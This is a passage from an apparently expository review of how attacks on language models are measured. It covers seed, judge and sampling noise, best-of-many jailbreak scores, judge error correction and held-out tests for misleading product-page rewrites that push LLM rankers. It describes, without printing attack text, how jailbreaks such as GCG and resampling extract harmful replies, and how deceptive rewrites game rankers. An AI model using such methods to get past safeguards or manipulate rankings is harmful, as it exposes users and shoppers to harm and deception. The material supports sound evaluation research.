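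As a check, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models fell between the two. Arena, the company that runs the leaderboard, replied that the difference is ordinary noise because the scores' uncertainty intervals overlap. That is true, but ordinary noise is enough to cause the winner's curse. Intervals of about 21 points either side imply a standard error of about 11. If 27 identical models had independent errors of that size, the best would be expected to score about 21 points too high.

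The two sides also disagree about how large the effect is in practice. Singh and colleagues' simulation isn't a reliable guide, because their summary gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions and the main text gives about 50 points from 20. In Arena's simulation, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, also points out that private testing can identify a version that really is better, and that helping companies find it is part of a benchmark's job.

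The published version then keeps collecting votes, which gradually correct a score that was high by luck. Arena said it would mark the score of any company that had tested more than ten versions at once as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

A researcher can create the same advantage for a new attack by testing 20 versions of it and reporting the best, while testing only one version of each older attack. With 100 items, independent errors and a true success rate of 50% for every version, the new attack would lead an older one by about 9 points on average. Panfilov and colleagues recommend giving the older attacks the same amount of tuning, which makes the comparison fairer.

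If no new test items are available, the statistical correction in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) gives a valid uncertainty interval for the winner, even when the candidates' errors are correlated. It requires the losing candidates' results, so readers can't apply it to a paper that reports only the best version. Unlike Chatbot Arena, which keeps collecting votes, a fixed list of prompts or products provides no new data, so an attack that won by luck keeps its inflated score until somebody tests it on new items.

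## How much does an attack's score change when only chance changes?

The winner's curse gets worse as the error in each measured score grows, so it matters how large that error is and where it comes from. If a researcher tests an attack again without changing the method, the target model or the judge, the score can still change for four reasons:

- The search starts from a new seed and ends with a different text, which may work better or worse.
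- The target model samples its replies, so the same text can put a product first in one reply and fourth in the next.
- The judge, if it is a language model, may label the same reply differently when it reads it again.
- The researcher draws a different set of test items, which may be a little easier or harder.

An attack on a product ranking needs no judge, so only the other three sources of noise apply to it. A bigger test reduces some of these more than others.

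### One text for every item

Suppose a search produces one text and the researcher tests it on every item, as a seller would with one rewriting strategy for all shoppers' queries. The variance of the measured success rate is then approximately

seed variance/S + item variance/N + run variance/(S × N × R),

where S is the number of independent searches, N is the number of items, and R is the number of times the researcher tests each text on each item. Seed variance is how much the texts from different searches differ in their true success rates. Item variance is how much the items differ in difficulty. Run variance is how much the result for one text on one item changes between repeats, whether because of the target model or the judge. The standard error is the square root of the total.

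This simplifies an equation that Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, uses for tests of language models. The equation divides the variation from each source by the number of times the test samples that source. The full version also has terms for combinations of sources, such as when a text happens to suit some items better than others.

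As an example, take standard deviations of 6 points between searches, 45 between items and 20 between repeats. (The last two together are about what a yes-or-no result varies by when the success rate is near 60%.)

| Searches | Items | Repeats | Seed term | Item term | Run term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 36 | 20.25 | 4 | 7.8 points |
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 36 | 20.25 | 0.4 | 7.5 points |
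| 1 | 400 | 1 | 36 | 5.06 | 1 | 6.5 points |
| 5 | 100 | 1 | 7.2 | 20.25 | 0.8 | 5.3 points |

Repeating each item ten times barely helps because it reduces only the smallest term. Running five searches helps much more and needs half as many test replies. But the search is often the part that takes the most compute, so researchers have a reason to run it only once. With one search, the standard error would be 6 points even with an unlimited number of items.

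In the same example, a quick rerun can make the score look more precise than it is. If the researcher repeatedly tests one text on the same 100 items, the scores will have a standard deviation of only 2 points. The real standard error is 7.8 points because it includes two larger sources of error that the reruns can't reveal.

Wang (2025) argues in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that repeated runs on a fixed set of questions measure the noise in the model's answers but miss the noise from the choice of questions. Leaving out the second kind is right only if the researcher cares about exactly those questions. Wang also found that when two models answer the same questions, much of the noise from the choice of questions cancels in the difference between their scores, and the noise in their answers is usually the larger part of what remains. Repeated runs are therefore more useful for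 comparing two attacks than for scoring one, and more useful than the table suggests. However, the differences due to luck in each attack's search don't cancel in the comparison.

Run noise can change many individual results and still hardly change the total. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) reports two identical runs of an AI system that tries to reproduce known flaws in the Linux operating system. Of 100 cases, 11 succeeded only in the first run and 7 only in the second. Most of these changes cancelled out, so the success rate fell only from 56% to 52%. If 18 cases switch independently, with either direction equally likely, the totals typically differ by about four cases.

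### A separate search for each item

Many attacks, such as the tree search in Nimase and colleagues' benchmark, run a new search for every item. A lucky search therefore improves the result for only one item, and most of the good and bad luck across items cancels out in the average.

In the formula, the seed term changes from seed variance/S to seed variance/(S × N). With 100 items and one search per item, it falls from 36 to 0.36, and the standard error falls from 7.8 points to 5.0. Chance in the search often changes the score on a single item by much more than 6 points, since the search may either find a text that works or fail completely. But the standard error of a yes-or-no score on 100 independent items can't exceed 5 points, however the variation is divided among searches, items and repeats.

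This is one more reason not to compare the two kinds of score directly. A single strategy used for all queries can look much better or worse than it should because of one lucky or unlucky search, even in a test with thousands of queries.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured several sources of chance in one jailbreak study. They attacked a model with 100 harmful requests, gave each request its own seeded search, and repeated the whole process three times. Success on the same request had an average correlation of 0.62 between runs. The overall success rate was 74%, so about 15 of the 100 requests must have changed between success and failure from one run to the next. If those changes were independent, the overall success rate would typically differ by about 4 points between runs.

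Most of the variation between runs came from the search, and little from the judge. When Alotaibi and Ahmed had the judge grade one full run twice, its two sets of verdicts on identical replies had a correlation of 0.93.

Differences between requests accounted for 69% of the variation in success in a statistical model of all the attacks in the study, including those on defended systems. Repeating the attack does not reduce this variation. Alotaibi and Ahmed give a 95% interval of 69% to 79% for the success rate on the undefended model, which is what 300 independent attempts would produce. But the study made three attempts at each of 100 requests. Allowing for the correlation of 0.62 between attempts at the same request widens the interval to about 67% to 81% for predicting success on new requests.

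Luck cancels out only if the searches are independent. In an earlier version of the study, Alotaibi and Ahmed used the same stream of random numbers for attacks on different defences. Where neither defence affected the search, both attacks ran the same search, so the defences seemed to fail on the same requests far more consistently than they should have.

### Chance at temperature zero

A target model's replies can vary even at a temperature of zero, which should remove sampling noise. When Alotaibi and Ahmed reran 700 prompts with greedy decoding, 6.3% of the replies differed from the originals, typically after matching them for about 450 characters. Computers process prompts in batches, and tiny rounding differences between batches can decide which of two almost equally probable words comes next.

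Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four small open models on 876 harmful requests with no attack text added. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, and a judge labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label across the 20 replies. The range was 5% to 12% across the five replies at temperature zero, and 13% to 24% across the five at temperature one.

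These percentages overstate how much an attack success rate would change. They count a request if even one of its replies got a different label, so they rise with the number of replies. In a success rate, changes in opposite directions would also cancel out. Yes-or-no scoring also reduced the average percentage from 25% to between 11% and 18%, depending on how partial help was counted.

Some of the changes at temperature zero came from the judge. Larsen looked at requests to which a model had given five identical replies. The judge gave mixed labels for 9 of 154 such requests with one model and 1 of 643 with another. Judge noise measured on one model's replies may therefore be a poor estimate of the noise on another's.

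Chance can also enter through an overlooked setting. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) examined ASB, a benchmark of attacks on AI agents (models that can use tools). Each time ASB's program started, it drew a new number called a hash seed, which changed the order in which it listed the tools to the agent. A new hash seed changed 14.2% of the verdicts on average for one small model, and 2.3% to 9.5% for six other agents. In a second benchmark, which always lists the tools in the same order, a new hash seed changed none of 397 verdicts. Tool order affects these agents much as product order affects a ranker.

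Recent commercial models are noisy too. Repeating an identical ASB run through the companies' own services changed 13.8% of the verdicts for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon. Because of this noise, the study couldn't measure the effect of the hash seed on those models.

### Ten harmful verdicts in place of one

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) studied how such settings affect jailbreak scores in *The Great Pretender*. They ran four attacks on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using five search seeds and two sizes of a judge model. A standard test counts an attack text as successful after one harmful verdict. When they required ten harmful verdicts in a row, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points across the 11 combinations. One attack's rate fell from 96% to 80%.

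Requiring ten verdicts made no difference when the judge's temperature was zero, but raising it to one cut one attack's ten-verdict success rate from 86% to 32%. (The paper's introduction describes this as an inflation of the single-verdict rate, but the detailed results report a fall in the ten-verdict rate.) The lack of any fall at temperature zero suggests that the judge scored the same reply ten times. If the target model had written ten new replies, some would probably have been harmless, which would have lowered the rate. The ten-verdict score therefore mainly measures how consistent the judge is, and is only weak evidence of how reliably the attack works.

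The ten-verdict rule measures a different quantity from a single-verdict test, so Monteuuis and colleagues' conclusion that single-verdict rates are biased upwards doesn't follow. If p is the chance that the judge calls a particular reply harmful, a single-verdict test estimates the average of p over all replies, while the ten-verdict rule, as the paper's appendix shows, estimates the average of p¹⁰.

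Suppose that the judge always calls 70 of 100 replies harmful, calls another 20 harmful 80% of the time, and never calls the last 10 harmful. Taking one verdict per reply gives 86% on average, which equals the average probability p of a harmful verdict, so the estimate is unbiased. The ten-verdict rule, which requires all ten verdicts to be harmful, gives 72%, because 0.8¹⁰ is about 0.11. A rule that required only one harmful verdict out of ten would give 90%, and by the same reasoning the single-verdict rate would seem too low.

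The ten-verdict rule removes some harmless replies that the judge flagged by mistake, but it also rejects many harmful ones, so being stricter doesn't make it more accurate. If the judge recognises a harmful reply 95% of the time, that reply has a 40% chance of failing the rule. Averaging the ten verdicts would reduce the judge's noise without changing what the test measures. Neither approach can correct a judge that is usually wrong about a certain kind of reply.

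The money may also be better spent on new replies than on new verdicts. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), a test of how well models answer questions about documents, collected three sets of answers from each model and graded each set three times. New answers caused 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variation in scores as regrading the same answers. The grades came from a panel of three judges, which should already have reduced the judges' noise.

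### Does the order of attacks survive a new seed?

In *The Great Pretender*, the success rate of most attacks differed by at most 20 points between the best and worst of five seeds. For one attack with the larger judge, the difference was 50 points under the ten-verdict rule. The order of the attacks stayed the same, and Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that researchers who only want to know which attack is better don't need to report the seed.

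The main weakness of this evidence is that it comes from ten prompts, so one prompt changes a run's score by 10 points. An appendix gives the number as 1,000, but the prompts come from JailbreakBench, which has only 100 harmful ones. The success rates quoted above are also all multiples of 2%, which is what ten prompts and five seeds would produce. If Monteuuis and colleagues computed their uncertainty intervals from 1,000 prompts, the intervals are about ten times too narrow.

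A spread of 20 points is about what noise would produce in such a small test. These attacks run a separate search for each prompt, so good and bad luck can partly cancel across prompts, but ten prompts are too few for much of it to cancel. If results changed between seeds as often as they did in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, five runs on ten prompts would typically span about 20 points. The 50-point spread is harder to explain by noise, because the typical span would be about 37 points even if every prompt succeeded or failed on a coin flip.

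The stable order is some evidence that the gaps between these attacks were large compared with the random variation in the search. But all five runs used the same ten prompts, so we can't tell from them whether other prompts would change the order. With a standard deviation of 45 points between prompts, the choice of prompts alone gives a ten-prompt test a standard error of 14 points. Part of this error cancels when the attacks are tested on the same prompts, but probably not all of it.

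Another comparison's ranking changed when more seeds were added. *Does DSPy prompt optimization weaken adversarial robustness?*, a post by the developer imranahamed (2026), compared three programs that automatically improve an AI agent's instructions, to see how well the agent then resisted malicious commands hidden in the data it read. After one run, the order from best to worst was BootstrapFewShot, MIPROv2 and GEPA. Averaged over three seeds, BootstrapFewShot had the lowest score on the harder attack, at 0.600, and the other two tied at 0.733. Each run had only five tasks, so the difference is between 9 and 11 successes out of 15, and the new order is hardly more reliable than the old one. The developer put the correction at the top of the original post and planned a larger test.

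*Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) compared two versions of an automated search for security weaknesses in AI systems. Each version was run with five seeds. One averaged 4.6 findings per run and the other 1.8, but a single run produced 16 of the first version's 23 findings. Without that run, its average would be 1.75, almost the same as the other version's.

Seed noise can also differ greatly between methods. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compared two defences, RepNoise and BECON, which are meant to stop an attacker from retraining an open model to be harmful. The table shows how harmful the model was after the attack in two settings, so a lower number means a better defence.

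| Attack setting | Defence | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer retraining | RepNoise | 15.7 | 44.4 | 36.9 | 32.3 |
| Longer retraining | BECON | 27.5 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 25.6 |
| Specific learning rate | RepNoise | 9.6 | 46.2 | 42.2 | 32.7 |
| Specific learning rate | BECON | 34.3 | 33.1 | 32.9 | 33.4 |

The main results used only the first seed, with which RepNoise won in both settings, but it lost in both with each of the other two. RepNoise's scores had standard deviations of 15 and 20 points across seeds, compared with less than 2 for BECON, so a single run is fairly informative about BECON but nearly useless for RepNoise. Even with three seeds, BECON's lead of 6.8 points in the first setting is smaller than its standard error of about 8.6.

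This rerun covered the two settings in which BECON, the paper's own method, had lost. BECON's single-seed wins need the same check, because RepNoise may have had an unlucky first run in those settings. Rerunning only the losses tends to favour the new method, even if every rerun is fair.

Running an attack with several seeds also measures only the variation caused by what those seeds change. In *SALSA*, Rajput and colleagues (2026) tested a jailbreak attack that samples its texts from a trained generator. Over five seeds, it succeeded on 98.6% of requests on average, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The strongest rival scored 99% in a single run, so the two are indistinguishable on this model. The spread is small partly because a success rate so close to 100% has little room to vary. The seeds changed only the sampling, and the 1.1 points don't include the uncertainty from training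 the generator, which might do better or worse if trained again from a new seed.

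## When do two attack success rates measure the same thing?

More seeds and more test items make a score more precise, but two precise scores can still measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate this with a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug are alive after two years, and 40% of patients on the standard drug are alive after three. With enough patients, the difference will be statistically significant, but it won't show that the new drug is better, because the trial followed the two groups for different lengths of time.

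In statistics, a score's estimand is the exact quantity it is meant to estimate. For an attack, the estimand is a probability of success. It depends on what counts as success, which requests or products the attack is meant for, what the attacker may do, and how the researcher combines several attempts into one result.

Chouldechova and colleagues say that comparing two attack success rates is meaningful only if their estimands, the quantities they are meant to estimate, are comparable and each score is a valid measurement of its own estimand. A confidence interval accounts only for sampling error, so it can't correct for a failure to meet either condition.

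### One set of results, several success rates

An invented example shows how much the method of combining attempts matters. A seller tests each of three attack texts on the same ten products. Text 1 puts products 1 to 4 in first place, text 2 puts products 4 to 7 there, and text 3 puts products 8 to 10 there.

| What the score counts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All 30 tests | 37% |
| The best single text | 40% |
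| Products for which at least one text worked | 100% |

All three figures are correct. The 40% is relevant to a seller who must use one text for every product, and the 100% to a seller who can try all three texts on each product and keep whichever works. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, jailbreak papers have used the label "Top-1" for both kinds of score.

### 392 attempts against one

The main example is a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2 13B Chat. The newer method, Generation Exploitation, had an attack success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for the older method, GCG. GCG is a white-box search like the one used in the coffee-machine attack.

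GCG ran for 500 steps on each request, and the model then wrote one reply to the final text. Generation Exploitation instead varied the model's sampling settings, drawing eight replies at each of 49 settings, or 392 replies per request. A scoring model picked the most promising reply, and the attack succeeded if the judge classified that reply as harmful. In effect, the 89% is the share of requests for which at least one of 392 replies succeeded.

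If each reply independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K replies is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If p is 1% and K is 392, the chance of at least one success is 98%. A request that the model refuses 99 times out of 100 will therefore almost always count as a success. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give GCG 392 attempts, using the texts it produces on the way to its final one. Without such a test, we can't tell from the 89% and 31% which method is better.

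In a rerun of the experiment with 49 replies per setting, the success rate of a single reply stayed near 20% across the settings, except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature.

These results are compatible because the average does not show how success is spread across requests. Suppose that at a low temperature the model always complies with 20 of 100 requests and never with the other 80. The single-reply and best-of-49 scores are then both 20%. If at a higher temperature it complies with every request 20% of the time, the single-reply score is still 20%, but the best-of-49 score is almost 100%. The actual change was in the same direction but smaller. On the smaller 7B version of the model, however, single-reply success rose noticeably with temperature, so the settings may have mattered more there.

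### The resampling baseline

An easy way to check any best-of-many score is to send the unmodified request the same number of times. Chouldechova and colleagues did this for a study that tested 17 jailbreak methods on 160 requests, with about 50 attempts per request. On Llama 2, one of the safest models in that study, the best method scored 88% and most of the others scored less than 60%. Resampling the unmodified requests 50 times at temperature 2 scored 83%.

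This is a good reason to demand the baseline, but it doesn't show that the best attack was only five points better. Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that the two scores came from different judges. They also report using the 7B model in the main text but the 13B model in an appendix.

Many of the 160 requests weren't clearly harmful either. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Requests like these raise the scores of the baseline and every attack, which leaves less room for a good attack to score higher than the others.

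In another test, searching for better text did help. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, attacked Llama 3.1 8B with 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The table compares plain resampling with a version of GCG. They estimate that one GCG step takes about as much computation as generating 92 replies. The third column uses that figure to express total computation in replies, assuming that their version takes as much computation per step as the standard one.

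| Method | Replies judged per request | Approximate total cost, in replies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain resampling | 50 | 50 | 46% |
| Plain resampling | 1,000 | 1,000 | 65% |
| GCG version, 5 steps | 50 | 510 | 64% |
| GCG version, 250 steps | 50 | 23,000 | 84% |

With 50 replies each, the long search beats resampling by 38 points, but it uses over 400 times as much computation. The five-step search does about as well as 1,000 plain replies with roughly half the computation. So the search helps, but the size of its advantage depends on whether the two methods get the same number of replies or the same amount of computation. The 65% for 1,000 plain replies is also uncertain, because an appendix gives 61% and 71% at two different temperatures.

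The two studies disagree about high temperatures. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues found that resampling worked best at a temperature near 1 and much worse at higher temperatures, because the replies became incoherent. Chouldechova and colleagues got their 83% at a temperature of 2. They used an older model and a different judge, and a judge that labels garbled replies as harmful could explain some of the difference.

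### Attackers can retry

Best-of-many scores are still legitimate, because someone who wants one harmful answer can keep asking until the model gives it, and a service with millions of users will sometimes produce even very rare replies. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues argue that single-reply tests therefore make models look safer than they are.

Best-of-many success is the right estimand for many jailbreaks but not for most ranking attacks, in which a seller tries to get a product ranked first. A shopper usually asks once, and the seller can't choose which reply the shopper sees. If an attack text puts a product first in 10% of replies, the product has an 88% chance of coming first at least once in 20 replies, but the seller's income depends on the 10% rate.

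The sampling study's remedy is to report the number of replies next to the score and to compare attacks at the same number of replies or the same total computation. This would change many existing comparisons, because in the attacks' published tests GCG gets one reply per request, PAIR gets up to 90, and Best-of-N gets up to 10,000.

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, by Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, likewise says studies should fix either the attacker's budget or the success rate. If neither is fixed, the comparison usually means little unless one attack is better on every measure. The paper adds that a company could notice and block thousands of nearly identical requests, so an attack that needs many attempts may be less practical than its score suggests.

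The number of replies can also change which model looks safer. The table shows success rates from the sampling study for GCG and a variant that uses a judge's feedback during the search.

| Attack | Model | 1 reply | 50 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Gemma 3 1B | 25% | 73% |
| GCG | Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 65% |
| GCG with judge feedback | Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 84% |
| GCG with judge feedback | Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 68% |

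Against GCG, Gemma looks safer with one reply and less safe with 50. With 100 requests, both gaps are only slightly larger than their standard errors, so the reversal could be due to chance. The other attack gives better evidence that the number of replies matters, because the models tie with one reply and differ by 16 points with 50.

### How judge errors bias a score

Even when two estimands match, the judge can distort the scores. Two error rates describe a judge. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of genuine successes that it marks as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. If a is the true attack success rate in a single-reply test, then

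expected score = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which an attack works equally well on two systems and the judge is equally accurate on both. The following rates reproduce their result:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected score | 46% | 60% |

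System B appears much less safe only because the judge makes a different kind of mistake on it. With 10,000 test items per system, the 95% interval for the gap would be about 12.6 to 15.4 points, although the true gap is zero.

A judge's errors can also distort a comparison of two attacks on one model. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that garbled attack text may lead the model to write confused replies, which some judges mistake for harmful ones. They also cite an attack for which the choice of judge changed which of two models looked safer. A judge based on fixed rules gave the attack a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a language-model judge gave it 64% and 36%.

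If the error rates are known, rearranging the formula gives the true success rate:

a = (score − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

The correction recovers 50% for both systems in the example. But the researcher needs human labels to estimate TPR and FPR for each combination of attack and model. If the two rates are nearly equal, the correction divides by a number close to zero, so small errors in the estimates produce large errors in the result. If they are equal, as they are for a judge that flips a coin, no correction can recover the success rate.

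False positives also accumulate over many attempts. Suppose a model never gives a harmful reply, but a judge wrongly flags 1% of its replies. If the mistakes are independent and each request is tried 392 times, 98% of requests will have at least one flagged reply, by the same calculation as before. The reported success rate would then be 98%, even though the true rate is zero.

### What human raters found

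*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested how large these errors are. The study ran five attacks on four open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. Human raters scored replies from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and scores of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 replies themselves and paid for another 4,272 labels, which makes 6,642, although one passage gives the total as 6,442. When the researchers checked 90 paid assignments, they agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless labels.

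*A Coin Flip for Safety* then compared four judges with the human labels on 2,746 replies. For each combination of attack and model, half of the replies were harmful. The judges' accuracy depended heavily on the combination. On unmodified requests, one judge correctly classified 45% of replies from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from the larger Gemma model. Changing the threshold at which a judge calls a reply harmful didn't solve the problem.

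In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate, but it had the lowest after a correction for the judge's precision (the share of flagged replies that are actually harmful). However, the correction multiplies the success rate by the precision, which treats each request as though it had only one flagged reply. A request with several flagged replies is more likely to have at least one that is actually harmful.

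The "coin flip" result also comes from a selected set of replies. To save labelling costs, the study had people label only the replies that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged. This removed most of the obvious refusals, which any judge would probably get right, so the four judges would be more accurate on a complete set of replies. The result still matters for published scores, because an attack gets credit only for flagged replies.

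People rated 1,437 (22%) of the flagged replies as harmful. The paper prints this as 78%, apparently swapping the percentages for harmful and harmless replies. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues also had people check 400 replies flagged by StrongREJECT and found a higher precision, between 54% and 59%.

Precision figures vary partly because a judge's precision depends on how often the attack works. For a judge with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1, 90% of flags are correct when half the replies are harmful, but only 32% are correct when 5% are harmful. The precision measured on one attack therefore can't safely correct the success rate of another.

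Beyer, Scholten and colleagues used their check to test whether judge errors explained the gains from resampling. For GCG against Llama 3.1 8B, correcting for these errors lowered the score from 32% to 25% with one reply, and from 65% to 62% with 50 replies. The first correction implies a precision of nearly 80%, but they report 59%, which would have lowered the score to 19%. Resampling still helps a great deal with either figure.

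The small correction for 50 replies depends on the judge's mistakes being independent. They may not be, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which the four judges almost always agreed and were still wrong. If a judge keeps misreading replies to the same request, several flagged replies are hardly better evidence than one.

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues compared two common judges on more than five million replies and found biases of up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% between models. They recommend reporting results from several judges and checking about 100 replies by hand for each new attack or defence. Using several judges can reveal disagreements, but agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right, so the hand check is more useful. Beyer and colleagues also note that automated judges are the only practical way to score large tests and that researchers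 keep improving them.

Human labels also depend on a definition of success. The raters in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave wouldn't work. A study of real-world danger would need a stricter rule. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, point out that some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, although some developers never trained their models to refuse it. They recommend testing each type of harm separately, so that a combined score doesn't mix a model's weaknesses with its developer's choices.

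### A truthful rewrite as a control

A ranking score avoids judge errors but can still measure the wrong thing. Suppose a seller replaces a product page with a misleading one and the product rises in the ranking. The misleading claims may have caused the rise, or the ranker may handle the new page's format better.

In *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a control to separate these explanations. They wrote 600 shopping requests for six types of product, such as baby monitors and office chairs, and collected about 20 candidate products for each request. For every request they chose three target products, nearly all of which failed at least one of the shopper's requirements. They tested each target with its original page, a misleading rewrite and a truthful rewrite. Both rewrites used the same ten-line template, but the truthful one kept the statement of the product's main flaw.

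The table shows how often the target reached the top three, averaged over eight kinds of misleading rewrite.

| Ranker | Original page | Truthful rewrite | Misleading rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2% | 3.4% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 5.8% | 8.1% | 78.3% |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 12.4% | 12.7% | 90.9% |

The template alone added at most 2.3 points, so it explains very little of the attack's effect. The amount of text can't explain the effect either, because the sources had almost the same total length in all three conditions. These controls provide much stronger evidence than a comparison with only the original page.

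The choice of control matters more for another score, the share of lists in which the first product fails one of the shopper's requirements. For Gemma, this share was 22.7% with the original pages, 16.9% with truthful rewrites and 75.6% with misleading ones. The attack therefore raised it by 53 percentage points compared with the original pages and by 59 compared with the truthful rewrites. The truthful rewrites probably helped the ranker by stating the flaws plainly.

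This second score also depends on correctly labeling which products meet which requirements. A language model wrote the labels, and two people independently checked 540 of them. One person agreed with the model's label in 79% of cases and the other in 75%, and the two agreed with each other in 77%. Many disagreements were about products with unclear evidence. Errors of this size make the exact percentages uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain a difference of more than 50 points between conditions that use the same labels.

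Comparing the attack with the truthful control rewrites doesn't show how much of its effect comes from hiding a product's flaw. One kind of misleading rewrite added claims about popularity and made the product more prominent on the page, but under the study's rewriting rules it left the statement of the flaw in place. It still put the target in Gemma's top three 79.3% of the time, almost exactly the average for all eight kinds. The truthful rewrites also used flat, neutral language, so the comparison combines the effect of misleading claims with the effect of ordinary sales talk. Separating the two would require another control page that is as enthusiastic as the attack but entirely true.

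## What should be held out: products, queries, prompts or models?

A control such as a truthful rewrite can explain why a product rose in one test, but it can't show whether the attack would work elsewhere. To find that out, a researcher has to test the attack under conditions that the search never used. Which conditions to keep out of the search depends on the claim:

| Kept out of the search | Claim that the test can support |
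|---|---|
| Products | The attack works for other products or against other competitors |
| Queries | The attack works for requests that the seller did not anticipate |
| Ranking prompt | The attack works when the shop words its instructions to the ranker differently |
| Model | The attack works on a ranker that the search never used |
| Search pipeline | The edited product still gets as far as the ranker |

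An attack can pass one of these tests and fail another. In Nimase and colleagues' benchmark, for example, shuffling the product order during the search did not make the attacks robust to an unfamiliar shop prompt.

The choice also depends on what the search produces. A text written for one coffee machine can't promote a different product, so a researcher can only test it with new competitors, queries, prompts and models. A general rewriting strategy also needs a test on new target products.

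Changing everything at once comes closest to real use, but a drop in the score could then have several causes. Testing old and new queries on both old and new models gives four scores, which show how much each change affects the score.

### Leakage between the search and the test

Leakage means that something in the test set has already influenced the search. Suppose a shop lists the same kettle in black and in white. If the search uses the black kettle and the test uses the white one, text fitted to the first will probably work on the second, so a good test result is little evidence that the text will work on new products. Competing products can leak too. If one popular kettle is in most of the lists, text fitted to compete with it will do well in both the search and the test.

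Researchers usually split their data by query, which prevents neither problem. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) divides its commercial queries into 1,667 for training and 416 for testing. *E-GEO* also splits by query, drawing its test queries at random from 13,746 shopping requests that are based on posts in a Reddit forum and each come with a list of ten Amazon products.

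The same product can therefore appear on both sides of E-GEO's split. The lists have 137,460 places but only 86,057 different products, so more than a third of the places hold a product that also appears elsewhere. Given this repetition, if the lists were drawn at random, the 2,000 test targets would appear at least about 130 times in the 1,500 lists used by the search, mostly as competitors. Near-copies can also appear on both sides, because E-GEO removed similar listings only if their titles began with the same few words.

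This overlap probably did little harm in E-GEO, which searches for a general prompt for rewriting any description. The model that revises the prompt sees earlier versions and their scores but not the products, so it has little chance to exploit the quirks of one listing. The same split would be much riskier for a search that fits text to particular products or rivals.

One remedy is to keep all lists that share a product on the same side of the split. That is difficult with E-GEO, where the ten products in an average list appear at least six more times in other lists. Linking lists that share products would probably join most of a category into one group. Holding out whole categories is simpler, for example by searching on kitchen goods and testing on shoes.

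Testing an attack on a new product category is harder, and it supports a broader claim than someone who sells only coffee machines may need. A low score could mean that the attack does not generalize to that category, or that rankings there are hard for any attack to change. Holding out each category in turn makes the result depend less on one unusual category.

### New queries and new models in E-GEO

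The main experiment in the 2026 revision of *E-GEO*, by researchers at MIT and Columbia, held out both queries and models. It started with 15 hand-written prompts that told GPT-4.1 how to rewrite a product description, for example in an authoritative tone or with a list of common questions. The researchers used 1,000 pairs of query and target product for training, 500 for validation and 2,000 for testing.

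After each batch of 100 training pairs, an optimiser (also GPT-4.1) revised the rewriting prompt using scores from four rankers: GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. Each revision was meant to improve the result on the worst ranker without hurting the result on the best. Each search ran for 20 batches and kept the prompt with the highest average validation score. The search did not use GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

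The test covered the two held-out rankers and three of the four used in the search. Of the 75 combinations of prompt and ranker, 63 improved. The table averages E-GEO's results over the 15 prompts. Each score is the number of places the target product moved up, so a negative score means the rewrite moved the product down.

| Ranker | Used in search | Score before | Score after | Change | Prompts that improved | Prompts above zero after |
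|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | No | −0.79 | −0.08 | +0.70 | 15 | 4 |
| Claude | No | −1.05 | −0.14 | +0.90 | 13 | 5 |
| Gemini | Yes | −0.88 | −0.15 | +0.73 | 13 | 6 |
| DeepSeek | Yes | −0.72 | +0.08 | +0.80 | 12 | 11 |
| Llama | Yes | −0.34 | +0.37 | +0.71 | 10 | 14 |

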